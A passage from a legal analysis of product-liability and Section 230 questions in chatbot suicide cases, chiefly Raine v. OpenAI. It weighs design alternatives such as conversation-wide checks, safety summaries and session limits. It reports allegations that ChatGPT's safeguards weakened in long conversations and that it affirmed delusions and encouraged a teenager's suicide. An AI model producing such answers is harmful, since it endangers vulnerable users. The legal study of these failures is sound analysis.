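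On updates, the directive suits chatbots better than the Senate bill does. A software maker can remain liable for a defect caused by an update it controls, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If a developer learned that its safeguards weakened in long conversations and could repair them remotely, it could not defend itself simply by showing that the model met the standards of its release date. The directive also lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence. A family trying to prove that safeguards weakened could use such an order to obtain the developer's tests of long conversations, which have generally been much harder to get in Europe than through American discovery.

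Under the directive, the injured person still has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the harm. Not every unsafe answer will be a defect, and European judges will face the same uncertainty about what failure rate is acceptable. The starting date may also cause disputes, because a chatbot that was available before 9 December but changes every few weeks has no one obvious date on which it entered the market.

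### Federal limits on state law

In the United States, Congress could also make developers harder to sue, because under the Constitution a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (pre-emption). The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections. Other proposals would restrain the states without creating a federal right to sue. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium on state laws regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

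Developers have a fair argument for a single national rule. Ten states are now suing OpenAI over the same chatbot, and the company cannot easily run a differently trained model for each. But a moratorium with no federal replacement would only remove the states' rules.

A moratorium's effect on the lawsuits would depend on its wording. If it covered only laws written specifically for AI, it could block California's law on companion chatbots and the state's statute preventing developers from blaming an AI system's autonomy. The Raines could still sue for negligence and Florida for deception, because those laws apply to every business. To stop those cases, Congress would have to exempt AI developers from legal duties that bind toy makers, hospitals and radio stations.

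## Whether Section 230 protects the developer

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects internet companies from some state-law claims over what other people post. If it also covers what a chatbot writes, it could defeat both the Raines' design-defect claims and their negligence claims, because it blocks state-law liability that is inconsistent with it, whatever the legal theory. OpenAI argued in its November 2025 court filing that Section 230 bars the family's claims, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The San Francisco court has not yet ruled on that argument.

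### What the statute requires

Under the key sentence of the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, a company that runs an "interactive computer service" must not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider". To be protected, a developer has to show that it runs such a service, that the lawsuit treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that somebody else provided the information.

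OpenAI should have little trouble showing that it runs an interactive computer service. The definition covers any system that gives multiple users access to a computer server, which describes ChatGPT however long the conversation. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) point out in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that a model running entirely on the user's own device may be an exception.

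Whether a lawsuit treats a company as a publisher depends on the duty the company allegedly broke. Publishers decide what to print, change or withdraw, so a claim that a website should have deleted a post treats the website as a publisher. The Raines can argue that OpenAI's duty was to design a reasonably safe product. OpenAI can answer that a safer ChatGPT would just be one that withheld certain answers, as publishers do. Both descriptions fit a safeguard that weakens over a long conversation. As with the free-speech defence, much depends on the fix the family proposes.

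The developer's biggest difficulty is showing that somebody else provided the information. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. The same text can therefore have two providers, and a company that helped write it is not protected merely because a user helped too. OpenAI's model is still writing the replies late in a long conversation, even if the despair or delusion in them came from the user.

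Courts have read "developing" fairly narrowly. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, asked whether the service had contributed the material that made the content unlawful. A chatbot that told a user his delusion was true would have done so, because it supplied the statement he was suing over, but one that only corrected the spelling in his message would not.

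### The argument for immunity

The best argument for immunity is that a language model learns from text other people wrote, and courts have protected services that process such text automatically. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 covered the snippets Google generates to summarise search results. The statute's definitions also include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a developer could argue that a language model digests content on a much larger scale.

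Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that Section 230 protects the developer during the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*. He said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking or digesting content, and that such output is not protected. His remark is not a ruling, but the reasoning is sound. Section 230 covers information provided by another. AI models learn to write from other people's text, but so do novelists, and nobody concludes that their novels are information provided by another.

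An argument based on the user's own messages fits long conversations better. In the experiments on safeguard degradation, a model's answer to the same final message changed depending on what came before it. The user wrote much of that earlier text, so the developer could argue that the user produced the unsafe answer. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested the law might come to treat models and users as "co-creators", according to Reason. The same article quotes the legal scholar Jess Miers, who finds it hard to justify liability when a company has built reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them.

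However, a user who keeps talking is not deliberately getting around the safeguards, and a co-creator is still responsible "in part". The earlier text also includes the chatbot's own answers, and Weilnhammer and colleagues found that these can affect how safely it responds later. So at least some of the text that weakens a safeguard comes from the developer's own model.

Developers can also compare safeguards to content moderation. A separate part of Section 230 protects companies that restrict access to objectionable material in good faith. Congress was responding to a 1995 New York ruling that had treated an online service as a publisher because it screened some of its users' messages, which discouraged other services from screening at all. OpenAI could argue that blaming it for an imperfect safeguard would likewise discourage developers from adding safeguards. Henderson and colleagues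 accept that safety training often works like a moderation policy. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) a federal court in California held that a website did not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate content.

Section 230's moderation provision protects companies that are sued for removing material. The families are suing over what ChatGPT wrote, so OpenAI would need the protection for other people's information, which depends on who composed the answer. X was moderating its users' posts, while OpenAI's safeguards restrain its own model, much as a newspaper checks its own reporters' copy. The fear that liability would reward developers for having no safeguards also seems exaggerated, since a jury is unlikely to find such a developer more careful.

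### From quotation to new text

Henderson and colleagues argue that Section 230 protection depends on how a system produces its text. A system that can only quote existing sources word for word is the closest to a search engine and the most likely to be immune, but even its protection has limits. They give the example of a system that is asked what to do during a seizure and answers with advice from the "Do Not Do This" part of a medical website. Every word comes from the website, but the system created the dangerous meaning by removing the context.

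Many chatbots can also search for sources and paraphrase them. Henderson and colleagues think this paraphrasing deserves some protection when it stays close to the source, but the model can add claims that appear in none of its sources. A Munich court addressed this problem under German law in 2026, after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, according to a July report on Techdirt's *liability* page.

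An ordinary chatbot answer is even less like quotation, because the model writes new text. Henderson and colleagues consider immunity unlikely in many such cases, though they allow for exceptions where a model copies passages from its training data or reuses what the user typed. One conversation can contain all of these, so a court would have to assess each answer separately. If ChatGPT quotes a helpline's website and then assures the user that his persecutors are real, Section 230 might cover the quotation but probably not the assurance.

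Henderson and colleagues argue that the training method also matters, because a company looks more like the author of its model's answers when it hires people to write and rate sample answers than when it relies on ratings that users give without its direction. But training that the company controls is safer. Microsoft's Tay, an early chatbot that learned from the public, soon produced abuse because users manipulated it. Safety training of the kind OpenAI describes is therefore a reason to treat the model's answers as OpenAI's own. I don't expect this to decide many cases, since a developer has little claim to immunity for newly written answers anyway.

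### Rulings on design, recommendations and AI-written advertisements

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is the leading case on design claims. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. After three young people died in a high-speed car crash, their parents alleged that the filter had encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the negligent design claim proceed because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product was separate from any duty it had as a publisher, and because Snap had built the filter itself.

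Plaintiffs in chatbot cases often cite *Lemmon*, but it only partly supports them. The parents in that case expressly disclaimed liability based on the content the filter produced. A family that blames a weakened safeguard cannot do the same, because the safeguard's failure caused harm only when the chatbot wrote something dangerous.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) helps plaintiffs more. A ten-year-old girl died after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of a dangerous challenge. A trial judge dismissed her mother's suit under Section 230, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, revived it. The judges reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, not information provided by someone else. If recommending someone else's video counts as the company's own expression, writing a new paragraph surely does too. However, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California,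 protected a website's automated recommendations in 2019, so a federal court there would look to that decision before *Anderson*.

*Anderson* also shows why a developer that calls a chatbot's answers its own protected speech will struggle to argue under Section 230 that somebody else provided them. Character Technologies avoided this conflict in *Garcia* by relying on its users' right to receive speech, which does not require the company to be the speaker.

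Two rulings from the federal court in Northern California concern text that generative AI helped to write. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued over scam advertisements that used his image. In that case and in *Bouck v. Meta*, decided on 24 March 2026, the court distinguished between publishing an advertisement and contributing enough to it to lose immunity. It set no fixed rule and treated the extent of Meta's contribution as a question of fact. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes judges as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 at the motion-to-dismiss stage when plaintiffs allege that AI tools materially contributed to unlawful content. Meta could name outside advertisers as a source of the content, but OpenAI can name only the user, who in these cases is usually the person who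 was hurt.

The highest court in Massachusetts went further on 10 April 2026, in the state's suit against Meta over Instagram's effects on children. It held unanimously that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if the claim seeks to hold the company liable for the content of what it published. The state's complaint about features such as infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts, was "indifferent as to the content published", so Section 230 did not bar it. The court also let the state pursue its claim over Meta's own assurances that Instagram was safe.

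Goldman criticizes the ruling in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026). He argues that a newspaper's decision to put a story on the front page is as much a publishing decision as its choice to run the story, so claims about presentation should fail too. This objection is serious in a social media case, but it helps a chatbot developer much less because Goldman is defending the freedom to present other people's content.

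Section 230 still defeats many claims about other people's content. In September 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit alleging that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe despite scam apps, though the plaintiffs may amend it (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). OpenAI might cite that ruling against the states that accuse it of misleading parents about safety. But OpenAI itself made the model whose safety it advertised, while the scam apps came from outside developers.

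### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

*K.G.M.*, which led to the March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube, is the fullest example of how a court can try a design case without breaching Section 230. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, alleged that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Judge Kuhl had already dismissed the product liability claims in the wider litigation, so the case went ahead on claims of negligence and negligent failure to warn.

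Meta tried to end K.G.M.'s lawsuit before trial by arguing that infinite scroll had merely led her to content that other people had posted. Judge Kuhl refused in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). She wrote that a feature could itself cause harm even if it worked by drawing the user towards harmful content, and noted that K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her. She also rejected the idea that Section 230 applies whenever the injury would not have happened "but for" somebody else's content. The jury would have to decide whether the features or the posts had caused the harm.

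*Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) recounts that jurors were told they could not hold either company liable for allowing other people's content on its platform or for recommending it to K.G.M. They could consider only harm from the platforms' own design or operation. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) asked whether Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram and whether it had failed to warn of a danger, but did not ask about strict liability. Calvert, a critic of the verdict, writes that the plaintiff's lawyers won by treating the platforms as defectively designed goods, which loosely describes their strategy but not the legal basis of the verdict.

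On 25 March 2026 the jury answered yes to both questions for both companies. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, a total of $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google, YouTube's owner, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

Meta asked Kuhl to throw out the verdict, arguing that K.G.M. had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Kuhl refused on 9 June (Insurance Journal, 2026). She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on the platform", according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. She noted that she had repeatedly told the jury not to base liability on anything Section 230 protected.

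Kuhl rejected the First Amendment defence for much the same reason. Meta relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court recognised that platforms have free-speech rights in moderating and arranging posts. Kuhl held that *Moody* had not addressed harm from a platform's design, which she called a "very different question" from harm caused by its content.

Critics doubt that anyone can separate a product's design from its content. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* argues that infinite scroll and autoplay matter only because of the content they deliver. That seems right about how people get hooked, but it does not settle the legal issue. Slot machines would addict nobody without the chance of a prize, yet their design still affects how long people play.

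Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July 2026 and YouTube followed on 13 July, according to *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026). California civil appeals often take more than a year.

### How far K.G.M. applies to a chatbot

K.G.M. had to show that features, not posts, harmed her, because other people wrote the posts. A chatbot plaintiff can avoid that burden if the court treats the developer as the author of the chatbot's answers. Section 230 should therefore be a weaker defence for OpenAI than it was for Meta, and the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner reaches the same conclusion.

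Part of Kuhl's reasoning also applies directly. The Raines allege that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to stay in conversations about suicide and that its memory feature encouraged dependency. These allegations resemble the one about infinite scroll because they concern how the product kept Adam talking.

Safeguards that weaken are different because they do harm only through what the chatbot writes. If a court decided that chatbot answers were somebody else's information, an instruction like Kuhl's would leave the jury little to consider. A plaintiff who relies on weakening safeguards therefore needs to win the argument about who wrote the answers, an argument K.G.M. never had to make.

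The same difference makes the June order less helpful to families arguing against a First Amendment defense. Kuhl could set *Moody* aside because, on her view of the evidence, content did not cause the harm, but the Raines cannot say that about what ChatGPT told their son. If Meta wins its appeal on Section 230 alone, the chatbot cases may be largely unaffected, but a First Amendment win would give OpenAI a much stronger precedent.

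### Whether AI developers use the defence

In its filing in *Raine*, OpenAI invoked Section 230 as a defence over a death blamed on a chatbot. That defence is in tension with what the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023. At a Senate hearing that year, a senator reminded him that he had agreed on a podcast that the statute does not apply to generative AI. Altman answered that he did not yet know the right answer and that a new technology needed a new framework, according to the transcript in Marcus's *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all*. His remarks do not stop OpenAI's lawyers from raising the defence, because judges decide what a statute means.

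Other developers have shown less interest in Section 230. Character Technologies had not raised it in the case against it by October 2025, a researcher who worked on the case told Fortune (2025). The law firm Quinn Emanuel's April survey, *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), found that many chatbot disputes are based on theories that do not depend on Section 230. Even OpenAI has emphasised other arguments in a suit over the Florida State University shooting. In September 2026, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

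The defence has also become somewhat less useful in practice. Companies value Section 230 partly because it can end a lawsuit before the expensive stages begin. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta*, part of the federal social media litigation, that it had no jurisdiction over Meta's immediate appeal on Section 230. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that the judges did not decide whether Section 230 applied. Meta must now wait until the lower-court case ends before it can appeal. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that the decision will make it harder for services of every size to get out of lawsuits over their users' speech early.

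That ruling does not govern the San Francisco cases, because California's state courts have their own rules on appeals. But a developer sued in a federal court in the western states could lose its Section 230 defense at the start of the case and have to hand over its tests of long conversations before any appeals court considered that defense.

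## Whether a safer design was available and worth its costs

If Section 230 does not bar the Raines' suit and the court treats ChatGPT as a product, the jury will have to compare it with a safer chatbot OpenAI could have offered. In most states, the family would have to describe that safer chatbot and show that it was feasible. In California, OpenAI may have to prove that its design's benefits outweighed its risks. Who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal because OpenAI holds most of the figures a jury would want.

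### The Restatement's test

Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), reproduced in FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*, a plaintiff must prove that a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and that leaving out that design "renders the product not reasonably safe". Engineers can mostly settle whether the alternative would have worked, but the jury must judge whether it was worth having.

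The Restatement's commentary lists factors for that judgement, including how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was, what warnings came with the product, how much the change would have added to its price, and how it would have affected the product's usefulness and buyers' range of choice. Consumer expectations are only one of these factors, according to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*.

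Twerski and Henderson (2009), the two law professors who drafted the section, looked back on it ten years later in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*. They wrote that they had stated the classic test for negligence in plain words without using the word "negligence". They found that in the overwhelming majority of states, a design claim reaches the jury only if the plaintiff has plausible proof of a reasonable alternative. However, they were assessing a rule they had drafted themselves, and a more recent survey by Clune (2024) still describes a group of states that lets plaintiffs use the consumer-expectations test freely.

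Twerski and Henderson accept consumer expectations as a fair test for designs that malfunction and so fail at the job the product was plainly meant to do. A family could argue that a suicide safeguard malfunctions in this sense if it stops working in the conversations where it matters most. The argument is attractive, but it depends on treating the safeguard as the product. ChatGPT as a whole still answers, and a safeguard that fails in some long conversations has not broken down the way a brake has when the pedal does nothing.

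### California's two routes

The California Supreme Court set out the state's design-defect tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Ray Barker was using a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped clear, and falling lumber hit him. His expert testified that the loader needed outriggers (arms that steady it from the sides), a roll bar, and seat belts. The maker's experts replied that outriggers would have given the loader the abilities of a crane, and that a seat belt would have made it harder to escape. A chatbot developer can likewise argue that the plaintiff really wants a different product, or that the proposed safeguard is itself dangerous.

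The California Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or foreseeable use. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In weighing these, the jury may consider, among other factors, the gravity and likelihood of the danger, the feasibility and cost of a safer design, and that design's drawbacks for the product and the consumer.

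The court shifted the burden because feasibility and cost are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". That reasoning fits a language model very well, because only OpenAI can say how often each version failed at each conversation length, or which fixes it tried and rejected. If OpenAI never ran the relevant tests, the missing evidence hurts its case under *Barker*, whereas in most states it would hurt the family's. The shift applies only to strict liability, so the Raines would still bear the burden of proof on their negligence claims.

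Plaintiffs would still be unwise to go to trial without proposing a safer design, because a jury that hears only OpenAI's account of the trade-offs has little reason to reject it.

In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectations test to cases in which everyday experience is enough to tell jurors that a design fell below minimum safety. One of its examples was a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight. The driver in *Soule* blamed her broken ankles on the way her Camaro's front wheel had collapsed towards her in a collision. The court held that ordinary drivers have no idea how a car's frame should behave in a crash like that, so the jury should have considered only the design's risks and benefits.

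Where the test does apply, it is powerful. The maker cannot defend itself with expert evidence that the design was a sensible compromise.

### Texas and Florida

The Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* requires the plaintiff to prove that a safer alternative design would probably have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk, without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. The design must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the maker's control, using "existing or reasonably achievable scientific knowledge". A plaintiff could not avoid these requirements by pleading negligence instead, because the statute also covers negligence claims over defective products.

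The phrase about leaving the maker's control suits physical goods shipped to buyers, but ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own computers and arguably never leaves its control. A Texas court might choose the date of the model's launch, its latest update, or the conversation in which the user came to harm. A later date would help the family because more alternatives would have existed by then.

Florida relies mainly on consumer expectations. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2015), an appeal court had applied the Restatement (Third) to overturn a $14.2 million asbestos verdict for a man with cancer. The Florida Supreme Court rejected that approach and refused to require plaintiffs to prove that an alternative design was available, partly because a maker "plays a central role in establishing the consumers' expectations". In a Florida chatbot case, a jury could therefore consider how the developer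 had presented the product to parents and teenagers.

Florida plaintiffs cannot always rely on that test, however. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) describes a later medical device case in which the trial judge told the jury to consider only risks and benefits. An appeals court allowed this because the device was complex. OpenAI would surely argue that a language model is even more complex.

### What people expect at message 500

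The newest Californian ruling on consumer expectations is the Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). A two-year-old climbed into a Model X that had the key fob inside, put it in gear and drove it into his mother. She argued that nobody expects a child that age to be able to start a car. The court accepted that this might be true but ruled against her. It reasoned that injuries from products nearly always come as a surprise, so if surprise were enough, every product would be defective. It also reasoned that ordinary people had no shared assumptions about how a car should respond to a toddler at the controls, and that this car had safety features most cars lack.

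Mallory Harcourt had given up the risk-benefit test before trial, so she lost the whole case. The Raines have pleaded both tests.

OpenAI can argue that users know little about how safeguards work at message 500, because few people have conversations that long and those who do cannot see how the training or the classifiers work. The California Court of Appeal noted that the consumer-expectations test does not suit rare side effects of drugs, because consumers know little about how drugs work.

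The family's best comparison is with airbags, which the same opinion discusses. California courts have applied the test to an airbag that failed to inflate in a serious crash, because airbags are now commonplace. Drivers expect an airbag to inflate when they need it, even though few could explain how it works and most have never seen one inflate. People may similarly expect a chatbot that refuses to help with suicide to still refuse after hours of use.

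Whether jurors need an expert depends on what the chatbot did. If it encouraged a 16-year-old to die, they can see for themselves that something went badly wrong, and the failure is similar to the car exploding at the stoplight. If it mentioned a helpline at message 5 but not at message 500, there is no common understanding of how often it should have repeated the number. This is a problem for plaintiffs because most of the weakening that Moore and colleagues measured was a loss of protective answers like that referral.

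Proving degradation also creates a tactical problem for the family suing. Using experts to chart failure rates against conversation length makes the case look technical, and under *Soule* a technical case belongs under the risk-benefit test. In California, a claim based on degradation will therefore probably depend on whether OpenAI could have built a safer design.

### Reading the whole conversation

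One possible design is a separate check that reads the whole conversation instead of only the latest message. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege that OpenAI could already do this when Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, and that it would have detected signs such as growing isolation and farewells. If discovery confirms this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the check was infeasible. OpenAI's systems also allegedly flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm, so a cruder check could have kept a running count of those flags, using only scores the company already had.

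There is less evidence about how well such a check works. The gains OpenAI reported in May 2026 for long conversations came from training ChatGPT itself to connect earlier warning signs with later requests, so a separate check might do better or worse. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to make these connections "without overreacting in ordinary conversations", but it gave no figure for how often ChatGPT overreacts.

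False alarms are the main drawback, because people at risk make up a small share of users. The Raines' lawyers cite an accuracy of up to 99.8% for OpenAI's existing classifier. Suppose a check were right about 99.8% of people, whether or not they were at risk. OpenAI estimates that about 1,500 in every million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The check would find nearly all of them, but it would also flag about 2,000 of the other users, so more than half of its alarms would be false. That error rate is tolerable if an alarm only makes the chatbot more careful, but it would be disastrous if each alarm sent police to someone's home.

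An automated check of the conversation would reduce privacy less than it may seem, as long as no person reads the chats it flags. ChatGPT already processes as much of the conversation as fits in its context window to write each reply. The check would cost more to run as the conversation grew, but the developer could run it every 20 messages or so instead of after each one.

### Carrying warning signs between chats

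OpenAI's safety summaries have the best published evidence of any of these designs. They are short notes, written by a model trained for safety reasoning, that carry warning signs from one chat to another. Besides an improvement in safe answers, OpenAI reported that the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with the summaries and those written without them. This helps a plaintiff because it suggests that the design barely worsens the product for ordinary users.

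The accuracy score is a little worrying because a mistaken note that someone is suicidal or might hurt others could affect how ChatGPT treats that person in unrelated conversations. OpenAI limits this risk by keeping the notes only temporarily and using them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Even so, notes on users' mental health are some of the most sensitive information a company can store.

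OpenAI announced the summaries 13 months after Adam Raine died, but part of the design already existed in GPT-4o's memory feature, which carried personal details into new chats. The family can argue that if this feature could store Adam's age and interests, it could also have stored that he had talked about killing himself. OpenAI can reply that the summaries also required a specially trained model and advice from psychiatrists and psychologists about when to write a summary and how long to rely on it. The jury would need to know how long that work took and whether anyone had proposed it earlier.

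### Switching to a safer model

A developer could also let a more careful model take over when a conversation turns dangerous. OpenAI was testing such a system by September 2025.

The experiment by Nicholls and colleagues comes close to testing such a switch, because several models continued the same ChatGPT conversation. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro became riskier as the history grew, while GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 became more protective. Moving a troubled user from GPT-4o to one of the more protective models would probably have helped, at least in conversations like that one, but moving them to Gemini 3 Pro might not have.

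Both models that did well came out after Adam's death, so the Raines would need to show that OpenAI had another model in early 2025 that handled long conversations about suicide better than GPT-4o did. Only the company's internal tests could establish that.

A switch is gentler than a refusal because the conversation continues. But a person who has spent weeks confiding in a chatbot may notice that its manner has changed and feel rejected. Clinical research would be needed to establish how often this would happen and whether it would do harm.

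### Ending or restarting the conversation

Restarting the conversation is the easiest design to prove feasible, since any chatbot can open a new chat. Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, to five turns per session in February 2023 because long sessions could confuse it. The Nicholls experiment provides indirect evidence that a restart would also have helped with GPT-4o, whose average risk score was about a third as high with no history as with the full conversation.

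The same experiment suggests that a restart would make some newer models worse, because it would discard the history that had made them more careful. It would also erase the warning signs, unless the developer paired it with something like safety summaries. So a session limit that was sensible for one model could be a design flaw in its successor.

A fixed limit would also annoy many people who are in no danger, such as a programmer in the middle of a long task. In Texas, OpenAI could argue that such a limit substantially impairs the product's usefulness. A limit that applied only after repeated signs of risk would avoid most of that problem but would need a reliable way to detect those signs.

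In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the Raines' lawyers want a chatbot that stops talking about suicide altogether. OpenAI cannot easily say that this was impossible, because until May 2024 its guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. The lawyers also say that GPT-4o refused when Adam asked it for a picture of a famous public figure. However, OpenAI's guidelines read like directions to the people who prepared training examples, and a refusal learned in training may weaken in long conversations just like the model's other safety training. A stop that still worked at message 500 would have to come from software outside the model.

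A firm stop could also do harm. Some people write to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to, and a closed chat may confirm the negative beliefs they already hold about themselves. As a middle course, a group of clinicians proposed in a September 2025 open letter, cited in the complaint, that ChatGPT respond to the first sign of suicidal thoughts by making clear that it is not a person and can't give the help the user needs. It should then point the user to someone they trust or to the 988 line, they wrote. That may be right, but the letter is expert advice, not evidence from a trial. Nepal and colleagues' scripted conversations show how chatbots respond when simulated users decline help, but not what happens to real people afterwards.

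Letting GPT-4o ask users to clarify what they intended would have cost almost nothing. According to the complaint, OpenAI's rules barred it from asking and told it to "assume best intentions." A user might lie in response, but it is hard to see why a developer would rule out asking in advance.

### Less memory and a less human manner

The Raines' lawyers object to GPT-4o's memory and human-like manner, which they allege made Adam dependent on the chatbot. Both features were easy to change. Users could turn memory off, and OpenAI could have turned it off by default.

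The family's lawyers criticise OpenAI both for storing so much about Adam and for failing to use what it had stored to recognise an emergency. These criticisms are awkward to combine, but a chatbot could remember warning signs without remembering which compliments a lonely teenager responds to. OpenAI draws nearly this distinction when it describes its safety summaries as a record of safety facts and not as "general personalization or long-term memory".

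There is only weak evidence that a colder chatbot would be safer. Moore and colleagues found that claims of friendship, romance or a special bond became more common as conversations grew longer, which fits the family's account. But this finding does not show that removing the warmth would prevent dangerous answers. A user in distress may also be more willing to accept a referral from a chatbot that seems kind.

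The loss of usefulness is easier to document. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" over mental health, and that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". The family's lawyers reproduce the post in *Raine v. OpenAI* and dispute that ChatGPT was ever restrictive. OpenAI can cite the post as evidence of a real trade-off. But Altman also promised a version that would act like a friend "only if you want it", which suggests that OpenAI can make a human-like manner optional. A plaintiff could ask why it was not optional for 16-year-olds from the beginning.

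### Delaying the release

Delaying release is the weakest of the proposed alternatives. It is a decision about when to sell a product, but the Texas statute requires a "product design other than the one actually used". Delay also closely resembles the theory that failed in the *Gilead* litigation.

A delay would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to find and fix the weakness. The Raines' lawyers allege that the company had planned to launch GPT-4o later in 2024, and Adam began using ChatGPT regularly that September. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan and shipped the same model, he might still have been using it by the winter. In the meantime, everyone would have used an older model, which may have been no better in long conversations. The allegation about rushed testing is more useful in the negligence claim, where the family can argue that the testing was careless without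 having to call it a design.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people have 1 million high-risk long conversations and 1 billion ordinary ones with a chatbot in a year. Without a new safety check, 5% of the high-risk conversations, or 50,000, produce an unsafe answer. The check cuts the rate to 2.5%, which prevents 25,000 of these cases. It also wrongly interrupts some ordinary conversations, and whether it is worth its costs depends heavily on how many.

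| Invented figures | If it wrongly interrupts 0.1% | If it wrongly interrupts 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers avoided | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Ordinary conversations interrupted | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Interruptions for each unsafe answer avoided | 40 | 4 |

Forty interruptions are a small burden if each is a sentence asking whether the user is all right, but a large one if each user loses access for a day. The developer usually cannot interrupt fewer ordinary conversations without also missing more of the dangerous ones.

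If one in every 1,000 unsafe answers led to serious harm, the check would prevent 25 injuries a year. At the higher error rate, it would cause 40,000 interruptions for each injury it prevented. Most jurors would probably still accept that trade-off if the interruptions were brief and some of the injuries would have been fatal.

The answer changes again if interruptions hurt some of the people they are supposed to protect. Suppose the check also cuts off 300,000 high-risk conversations that would have stayed safe, and one in every 10,000 of those interruptions leads to a serious injury. The check would then cause 30 injuries and prevent 25, leaving people worse off even though it halved the number of unsafe answers.

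A jury would therefore need to know how often the version in question failed in conversations like the plaintiff's, how much the alternative would have reduced that rate, and how many ordinary users it would have interrupted. OpenAI can measure all of this. It would be much harder to find out how often unsafe answers lead to injuries, or what happens to people in distress after a chatbot cuts them off, because researchers would have to follow real people after their conversations ended. If nobody has done that research, its absence would count against OpenAI under *Barker* and against the family in Texas.

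### If no design removes the weakness

OpenAI does not have a defence merely because nobody knows how to make a language model perfectly safe in long conversations. The Restatement refers to risks that another design could have "reduced or avoided", and Texas law requires only a significant reduction. For example, a car without seat belts is defective even though seat belts do not save everyone.

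A developer has a defence if no feasible design would have made much difference at an acceptable cost. In law, the "state of the art" means the best that was technically possible at a given time. Other developers' practices are evidence of it, but an entire industry can be slow to adopt an available precaution.

A family generally can't argue that a chatbot should be off the market because nobody can make it safe enough. Twerski and Henderson call this "category liability" and write that American courts have never imposed it. The Restatement's commentary does allow liability for "manifestly unreasonable" designs, a phrase the AI LEAD Act also uses. An appeal court, quoted by the Florida Supreme Court in *Aubin*, described these as products so dangerous, and of so little use to society, that no rational person who knew the facts would choose them. ChatGPT, which millions of people use for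 homework and work, is far from meeting that description. A companion chatbot that did little except keep lonely teenagers talking would be more vulnerable to such a claim.

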